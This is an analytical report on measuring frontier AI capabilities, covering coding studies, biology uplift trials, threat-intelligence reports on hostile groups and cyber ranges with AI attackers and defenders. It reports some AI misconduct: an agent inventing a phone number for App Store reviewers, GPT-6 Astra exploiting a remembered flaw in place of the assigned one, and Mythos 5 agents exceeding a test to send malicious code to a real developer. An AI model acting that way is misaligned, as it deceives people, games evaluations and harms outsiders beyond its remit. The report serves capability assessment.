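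METR's time horizon would be a poor guide to the kind of work in the Remote Labor Index, where models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could do some coding and digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Whether AI speeds up programmers

To test how AI affects real programming work, METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

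Newer tools have probably reversed that result. In February 2026 METR reported on a second round, which began in August 2025. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true savings were likely to be larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the study because this kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful and developers become less willing to work without it.

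Programmers also need code that others will accept, but SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes a project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions. Kirgis and colleagues cite METR's main finding that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR allowed for this in its estimate.

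The agents had no chance to revise their code after comments from the maintainer, as a human programmer normally does, so the study doesn't show that the models could do only half of what their scores implied. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. The study is better evidence about unsupervised work, where nobody is available to send the code back. The maintainers' objections might matter very little to an attacker, because code that a maintainer rejects as untidy or hard to maintain can still work well enough to steal a password.

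Unsupervised research is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement reported in the paper. This is an early result based on one paper, and the standard is demanding, since most human research projects wouldn't match a discovery that researchers chose to publish.

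### Open-world evaluations

Standard benchmarks need tasks that testers can specify exactly, grade automatically and repeat cheaply, which rules out a lot of real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Researchers then study the logs in detail instead of computing an average.

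For their first such test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included producing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The researchers also found in the logs that it had invented a phone number for the reviewers. The test cost about $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review and $25 on writing the app. The researchers told Apple four weeks before publishing their results, because agents might soon be able to submit apps in large numbers.

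Apple would not have gotten that warning from a pass rate on programming problems. But one success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. If ten groups each try something that works one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will have a success to report. Measuring the success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 attempts, which would cost roughly $96,000 for the app. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer, so 96 attempts at that would cost nearly $2 million.

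These evaluations are also poor at ranking models, because luck can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Human help can make it unclear how much of the work the model did. Online conditions also change, so nobody can repeat the same test a year later. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks. That seems the right role, since a single success can show that something is possible, and many safety decisions depend on what is possible.

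### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

In 2026, models made progress on mathematics problems that nobody had solved. If their high scores in mathematics had come mainly from leaked answers or narrow practice, they should have stalled on such problems, and many sceptics of benchmarks expected something like that.

In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Linford 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). A research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, finding the proof by the third day (Linford 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2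 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

The test scores had pointed in the right direction and, if anything, understated the model's capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A model that could only just solve those problems and one that could solve much harder ones would both score close to 100%, so a benchmark that has reached its ceiling can completely hide further progress.

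AI can settle famous conjectures and still fail to design a good pilot experiment for Epoch AI, probably partly because a computer can easily check a proof once it is written in the right form. Developers can train models on many such problems, and a system can fail at a conjecture thousands of times without doing any harm. Epoch AI allowed one attempt, and the models had to judge for themselves whether the work was good. The published proofs also leave out the problems that the systems failed to solve, so they don't give a success rate.

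Dangerous tasks probably vary in the same way. Finding a flaw in a program resembles finding a proof, because the attacker can test each idea privately and needs only one to work. Running a fraud for months without arousing suspicion is more like Epoch AI's tasks. If so, benchmark scores are more likely to understate how much models can help an attacker find flaws, and to overstate how much they can help someone run a fraud.

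### When a score can be trusted

Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than the scores themselves. If two models are tested with the same harness and budget, and one does much better on fresh questions, that model is very likely better at that kind of task. This conclusion gets weaker as the gap narrows or the task of interest becomes less like the test. Scores near 0% or 100% are a poor basis for comparison.

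A high score is good evidence of ability when the questions are new, the grader checks the result that matters, and someone has read enough logs to rule out shortcuts. Anyone who wants to predict whether a model can finish real work should also test it on a sample of that work. They will need to repeat this for new models. The Remote Labor Index's automatic judge, for example, worked for older models but failed for newer ones.

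Low scores need the most care in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because people may use them to justify releasing a model. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Careful elicitation would reveal the ability 90% of the time if it were there, and a hasty test would reveal it 50% of the time. Assume that a model without the ability always fails. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

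careful test: (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

hasty test: (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

The two tests could produce the same score. To judge which score is closer to the capability being measured, a reader needs to know how much the testers spent, which tools they supplied, and what they did when the model refused. If a plausible attacker could spend more or use a better harness, the low score is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

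## Accounting for the people and organisations that use the model

What a model can do also depends on who is using it. Someone who asks poor questions or can't spot a wrong answer will get less out of it than a skilled attacker with a well-built harness. Military analysts have the same problem with doctrine, since what a force can do with its weapons depends on how it uses them. The best-known attempt to show how much doctrine matters is about twenty years old.

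### Biddle's theory of force employment

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) presents a theory of why armies win and lose conventional land battles. Biddle sorted earlier explanations into three groups. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists them as numbers, technology and force employment, which is how an army uses what it has. Most scholars had concentrated on numbers and technology, but Biddle argued that neither explains much unless one also knows how the army fights.

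Biddle's reasoning starts with the First World War. By 1917 artillery and machine guns could destroy almost any force that crossed open ground. Armies survived by adopting what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups that choose their own routes while other units fire to keep the defenders' heads down. Commanders place their defences in depth and hold reserves behind them. These methods are not secret, but they require well-trained junior leaders and superiors who trust them, so many armies have never mastered the system.

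Better weapons make these methods more important, as an invented example shows. Suppose artillery hits 10% of exposed soldiers and none of those under cover. An army that keeps nine in ten soldiers under cover loses 1% of its strength, and an army that keeps one in ten under cover loses 9%. If new guns hit 20% of exposed soldiers, the losses rise to 2% and 18%. The gap between the two armies' losses doubles, although both face the same guns.

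Biddle tested the theory with case studies, statistics and computer simulations, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*. He chose three cases that should have suited the rival explanations: Operation Michael, Operation Goodwood and the 1991 Gulf War. In March 1918 Germany had only slightly more divisions on the Western Front than the Allies, yet its attack in Operation Michael advanced up to 40 miles after years of near-stalemate. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen in Operation Goodwood, after a huge air bombardment. They lost several hundred tanks, gained about seven miles and failed to break through a deep German defence. The simulations let Biddle change how an army fought while keeping its weapons the same. In every test, force employment explained the results better than the rival explanations did.

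Troop numbers still affected these results. Germany far outnumbered the British in the sector it attacked in 1918, although earlier attackers with big local advantages had failed. An academic review, *Military Power* (2005), gives a fairly modest version of Biddle's claim, that force employment matters as much as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology.

Like situation awareness in air combat, force employment is hard to measure before a battle and easy to credit to the winner afterwards. The theory is also limited in scope, because Biddle left guerrilla and nuclear war out of *Military Power*, and winning battles does not guarantee winning the war. An AI assessor can borrow the idea that the same equipment gives different results depending on who uses it, but has to find out separately how large the difference is.

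### Novices on biology tests

The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have run controlled trials. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That raised the worry that a beginner using such a model could do an expert's work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with computer-based biology problems. The 57 participants answered questions from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used ordinary web resources, while others could also use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times the original level. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is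 an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But on most tests the models did better alone than the novices did with them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so part of the gap probably came from people overruling correct answers.

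Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that novices improve on the model's performance, because a few participants had found the questions posted online. The short-answer results also come from only ten people, who each answered many questions.

### Novices in a laboratory

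Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone. Both groups attempted five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

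The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large handicap to a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

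Other measures favoured AI slightly. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

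The table compares results from the two studies. The first three rows give average scores, and the last two give the share of people who succeeded.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 4.0 |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
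| All three core laboratory tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.8 |

Uplift estimates from such different studies are not directly comparable, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns. Still, AI helped most when novices had to find and apply specialist knowledge at a desk. It gave no clear advantage once everyone had the key paper, and little in hands-on laboratory work. A developer who had relied on the virology test would have expected much more uplift in the laboratory.

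Smaller trials, collected in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), had given mixed results. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people. Results from a ten-person laboratory pilot favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. In another Anthropic trial, which Zhang and colleagues say was about acquiring bioweapons, Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Those results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

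### Poor users or poor models

The laboratory result looks like poor force employment. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph can show what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so a lack of practice alone may not explain the result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause from the participants' conversations and notebooks. It examines a task that began with planning on a computer and continued at the bench. By the original count, 56 participants in the AI group ordered the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) finished, which suggests that most failed for lack of hands-on skill. But many had also ordered wrong materials. Only 29 went on to use a combination and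 method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished.

Many of the failures therefore began with bad plans, and the models had often given incorrect advice. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who recognised a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

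This weakens the case for treating inexperience as a lasting barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on long laboratory experience rather than a trial. Active Site's results support their argument for growing cells, but not for the core tasks as a whole. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a teacher.

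Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial, published in November, in which novices wrote plans with either the company's own Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because it was small, had one extreme result and included no laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, the best laboratory evidence is about models that are more than a year old.

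A large effect on novices in a laboratory would also not translate directly into harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

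Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The same model could therefore help experts more reliably than beginners, even though beginners need more help, much as better weapons gave a greater advantage to armies that already knew how to fight.

### How hostile groups organise their use of AI

AI companies' reports on users they have banned show what people with real aims do. In 2025, groups were mostly fitting AI into their existing routines, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). By 2026, some had rebuilt their routines around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

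A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and the drone industry. People chose the targets and adjusted the instructions given to AI agents. The agents monitored whether security products detected the operation's malicious software, and modified and rebuilt any that was detected until it no longer was. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

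Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network prioritised speed and volume. They collected passwords and access keys in bulk and let AI agents navigate each victim's systems, which the criminals often didn't understand. In one case they went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole victims' AI accounts and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing.

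A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates kept agents searching for flaws in security products around the clock. It saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so a new session could resume where the last had stopped. With one workflow, it found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In a separate case, a French-speaking activist working alone got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected to European politics.

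Influence campaigns show more clearly what an organisation adds. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, but few real people seem to have reacted to them. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Anthropic's models to write material for a local radio station, which broadcast it every day. Anthropic rated the radio operation at four on a six-point scale of reach and the agency's at two. The radio station gave the Russian operator an audience, which the agency lacked despite the volume of text it produced.

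Not every organised group succeeded. A weapons team in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude as a small engineering department, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Other companies have seen similar developments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that groups may use different models at different stages of their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* explains that Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but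 Google's discovery may have prevented that.

These reports cover a skewed sample of cases. Anthropic calls its cases notable rather than typical, and no company can describe the groups it failed to catch. Each company also knows more about what people ask its model to do than about what happens afterwards. The reports are therefore good evidence that a way of working exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is or how much harm it does.

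### Counting an attacker's techniques

Anthropic has also tested whether counts can identify the most dangerous users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They used a standard catalogue to list the attack techniques each user had sought help with, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

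The number of techniques a user tried had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The correlation for technical skill was nearly the same, at 0.28. The typical user tried 16 techniques. The account with the maximum score used 30, but so did some accounts with low scores. That account belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators stood out because they had built a harness in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack and decided what to do next.

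Using AI to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. Only 54 users did this, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all users.

The study is weaker evidence for applying Biddle's argument to hackers than it seems. Anthropic designed the risk score itself, and part of the score reflects how much the model contributed to the requested harm. Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Users who let an agent run most of an attack would tend to score highly even if they stole nothing. The study does show that a long list of techniques is a poor guide to what worries experienced investigators.

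### Whether capable agents make operators matter less

If an agent can run an attack from start to finish, an unskilled user might soon do as well as a skilled one. An assessor could then ignore doctrine and go back to measuring the model. Anthropic offers some support for this view. It concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because a lone activist, criminals and a state service had all run campaigns that would once have needed teams of specialists. On most biology tests, too, novices using the models did worse than the models alone.

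In the same report, however, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Autonomy made operations faster and cheaper, but it didn't determine how much damage they did.

Both findings can be true. Suppose an extortion attempt has a technical part and a business part, and both must work. A weak group has a 20% chance of succeeding at the first and a 10% chance at the second, so it succeeds 2% of the time. A strong group has chances of 80% and 50%, so it succeeds 40% of the time. If both groups use an agent that succeeds at the technical part 90% of the time, the weak group succeeds 9% of the time and the strong group 45%.

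The strong group's lead has shrunk from 20 times to 5 times, so operators matter less. But the remaining gap comes entirely from the business part, which the agent did not change. An assessor who looked only at the model would treat the groups as equal. The weak group has also gained far more in proportion. If there are many weak groups, they could account for most of the additional harm.

The lead would shrink further if agents learned to negotiate with victims and launder money as well as they break into networks, and nothing in principle prevents that. The more likely near-term change is that good methods become easier to copy. An army needs years of training to learn the modern system, but a hacker can download a harness that already contains much of the method. By September 2026, the way of working that Anthropic first described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker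 it investigated. Methods that spread this quickly give nobody a lasting advantage, but they make the average attacker more capable, and tests of the model alone would not reveal the change.

In biology the objection is weaker for now, because a person still has to do the physical work. Developers are watching for this to change. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. A simulation leaves out the handling errors that happen in real laboratories, so a good result would show that the model can plan and adapt, but not that the experiment would work.

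The objection is therefore strongest for digital attacks on weakly defended targets, where technical work used to be the main obstacle, and weakest where success depends on physical skill, money or an audience.

### What to ask about an organisation

An assessor will rarely have complete information about a hostile group, but even rough information can show whether a test score is likely to overstate or understate what that group could do with the model.

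- **What can it already do without the model?** A state laboratory may gain little in relative terms and still become more dangerous than a novice who gains a lot, because it has specialists and equipment to put behind a small improvement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user.
- **Would anyone notice a wrong answer?** Active Site's novices often acted on bad advice. A group with one competent biologist or programmer might have caught it.
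- **Which steps does it leave to the model?** If people still approve every move, the group works at their pace. If agents run overnight and keep records between sessions, a few people can attack dozens of targets.
- **Can it keep its access?** One platform for researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator was back within days. A safeguard on one model does less against a group like that than against a lone beginner.
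- **What does it have for the steps that the model can't do?** This could be a laboratory, a radio station, a buyer for stolen data or an employee inside the target. Insiders are a special case, because they can get around checks that would stop an outsider with a better model.
- **What happens after a failure?** A group that works out what went wrong and tries again will get more from the model than one that exposes itself with its first mistake.

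## Modelling how defenders respond

A well-organised group with a capable model can still fail if the people it attacks notice in time or have already repaired the flaw it relied on. Most attack tests measure only what a model can do to a target that stays as the testers built it, so an assessment needs to consider what defenders do as well as the attack score.

### A company network with nobody on guard

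The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to find out whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. The range imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

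In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. If Kimi K3's average includes its complete run, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The one complete run may matter more than the average to an attacker with many possible targets, because someone who tried ten similar companies could expect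 to take over one.

The two institutes said real networks would be harder because the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, models face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and the designers deliberately built in a path to the end. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone has directed it to and given it access. AISI had said of Mythos Preview that it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

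Alarms alone could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model finishes the 32 steps in 70% of undefended attempts, and that at each step a defender has the same independent chance of noticing the attack and ending it. If that chance is 2%, the model succeeds in 0.7 × 0.98³², or about 37%, of attempts. At 5%, it succeeds in about 14%, and at 10%, in about 2%. A careful attacker would try to lower that chance, but a model has no reason to do so on the undefended range.

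Models may be improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short hacking tasks. Average success rose from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% at evasion. The test had only 22 tasks across three areas, so it could have missed a modest improvement in evasion. But an assessor who averaged the areas would report a more dangerous model without noticing that the skill most useful against an alert defender had hardly changed.

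### Flaws that already have a fix

The July assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits, code that uses a software flaw to take control. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version of V8, a short description and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to get as far as it can.

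Many earlier tests counted a crash as success, although an attacker who can crash a program may be a long way from controlling it. Lee and Brumley split an attack into 16 stages. A model gets credit for reaching the faulty code, causing a crash, and gaining the ability to read and change memory. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, making the program run whatever code the attacker chooses. Software checks each stage.

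In May 2026, Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the top stage on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own harness. In July, Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41, while the best models averaged 20. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, all from partial progress. A reader who saw only that percentage might assume that Kimi K3 could take control in about a third of cases.

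By September, OpenAI had reported scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't directly comparable with the July average of 20 out of 41, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts reached the top stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's score may be too high because the model had probably seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered.

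OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39% on it and Sol 5.5%. Astra looks less capable on this version than on the original test, but much further ahead of Sol, its predecessor.

Every flaw in the original ExploitBench test has a published fix, so anyone who has installed the fixes is safe from those exploits. A high score shows that a model can turn a fix into an attack on people who haven't yet installed it. The harm depends on how many people delay updating and for how long, which the test doesn't measure.

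Updating software doesn't protect against a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find such flaws in a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

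Irregular got a less alarming result than OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from Sol's 34. It solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI had let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference. Irregular may also have defined "fully hardened" more strictly.

Both sets of tests included some defence through protections built into the software. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, varies these protections to measure how much they hinder a model. But built-in protections don't detect an attack in progress and alert someone who could respond.

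### AI on both sides

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks, first with no defenders and then against AI defenders that could tighten settings, watch for intruders and block them. The table shows how many targets the attacker captured.

| Network | Defender | Without defender | With defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
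| 6 machines | One agent controlling all machines | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling all machines | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 in 4 hours | 6 of 13 in 12 hours |
| Technology company | A smaller model | 11 of 13 in 4 hours | 11 of 13 in 5 hours |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range covers only the better defences. An agent guarding one of 30 machines made almost no difference, because the attacker went round it.

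The perfect defences are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the agents blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. A real company that did this would shut out its customers along with the attacker. The scoring counted only what the attacker captured, so it did not penalise the defender for this, just as The Last Ones does not penalise attackers for setting off alarms.

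Opus 4.6, defending the technology company's network, changed the passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new ones. The attacker read them there and eventually took control, but the defence had tripled the time needed, adding eight hours. That delay would be very useful if the company's staff were on their way in, but of little use if nobody would look until Monday.

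The smaller model, which comes from the lead authors' company, noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes but then locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker. An assessor who measured only detection speed would therefore have chosen the worse defender.

In another exercise, on a network of about 15 machines modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker captured no machines against either defender. Without a defender, the attacker had taken over the whole network, but this took about 48 hours over several sessions. It had captured three machines in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The sessions with defenders lasted less than seven hours, so their result of zero should be compared with three machines or a little more. The smaller defending model had also put its blocking rules on the wrong machine,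 and the attacker failed against it mainly because the network already had strong passwords.

The defenders had several advantages in these two professional exercises, including administrators' passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. Real defenders should know their own networks, but they seldom get a warning. Each pairing of defender and network had only one session, so luck could have changed any of the results.

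Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect such ranges to stay useful as AI improves, because a better model can play both sides. But the test would stay hard only if progress helped attackers and defenders about equally, and their own results suggest it may not. The smaller model was nearly useless as an attacker but defended the two simpler networks as well as Opus 4.6 did, so basic defence seems to need less skill than attack. On the technology company's network, Opus 4.6 was clearly the better defender.

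Evidence from a working system is rarer. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using AI agents to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials.

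AISI then fixed the flaws, so in this case the attacking skill helped the defender. Having a model simply read the platform's source code took the most staff time, although it had looked like the cheapest method. The model reported a large number of flaws as serious, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them.

People can also stop attacks that no range includes. During one AISI test, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and sent malicious code to a real software developer, who refused it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no resulting harm, but one refusal doesn't show how often developers would catch such code.

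AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and live response. By late October, no title on AISI's blog announced results from them. Public evidence about defenders is also thin. SecurityBrief US reported on a benchmark from Simbian, a security company, in which frontier models fell well short of defending on their own. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding is consistent with the mistakes that Opus 4.6 and the smaller model made.

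### When attackers and defenders both get faster

An assessor needs to know how quickly both attackers and defenders act. For example, if a flaw becomes public on day 0, an exploit is ready on day E, and a company installs the fix on day P, the company is exposed for P − E days, or for none if the fix comes first.

| Hypothetical case | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
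| Before AI | Day 30 | Day 45 | 15 |
| AI helps both sides | Day 2 | Day 20 | 18 |
| AI helps only attackers | Day 2 | Day 45 | 43 |
| AI helps only defenders | Day 30 | Day 20 | 0 |

When AI helps both sides, defenders install fixes more than twice as fast as before but are still worse off, because they save 25 days while attackers save 28. To get back to 15 days of exposure, defenders would have to install the fix by day 17.

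A benchmark of exploit writing would give the same result in the second and third cases, although the exposure is 18 days in one and 43 in the other. Once exploits take only two days to write, even an attacker who wrote them instantly would add at most two days of exposure. Almost all the danger then depends on how quickly people install fixes, so an assessor would learn very little about this kind of attack from further gains on the benchmark.

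The average time to install a fix can also hide exposure. Suppose half of all companies install a fix on day 5 and half on day 35. An exploit that arrives on day 30 comes ten days after the average installation date, but half the companies are still exposed for another five days. Attackers can look for the slower companies, as the group that broke into 600 firewall devices did when it moved on from better-defended targets.

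The example leaves out how many flaws people find and who finds them. If AI triples the number of flaws that become public, and each one causes 18 days of exposure, total exposure also triples. The same ability to find flaws can reduce or increase exposure, depending on who uses it first. If an attacker finds a flaw first, exposure begins before defenders know there is anything to fix, but if a defender finds it first and quietly installs a fix, there may be no exposure.

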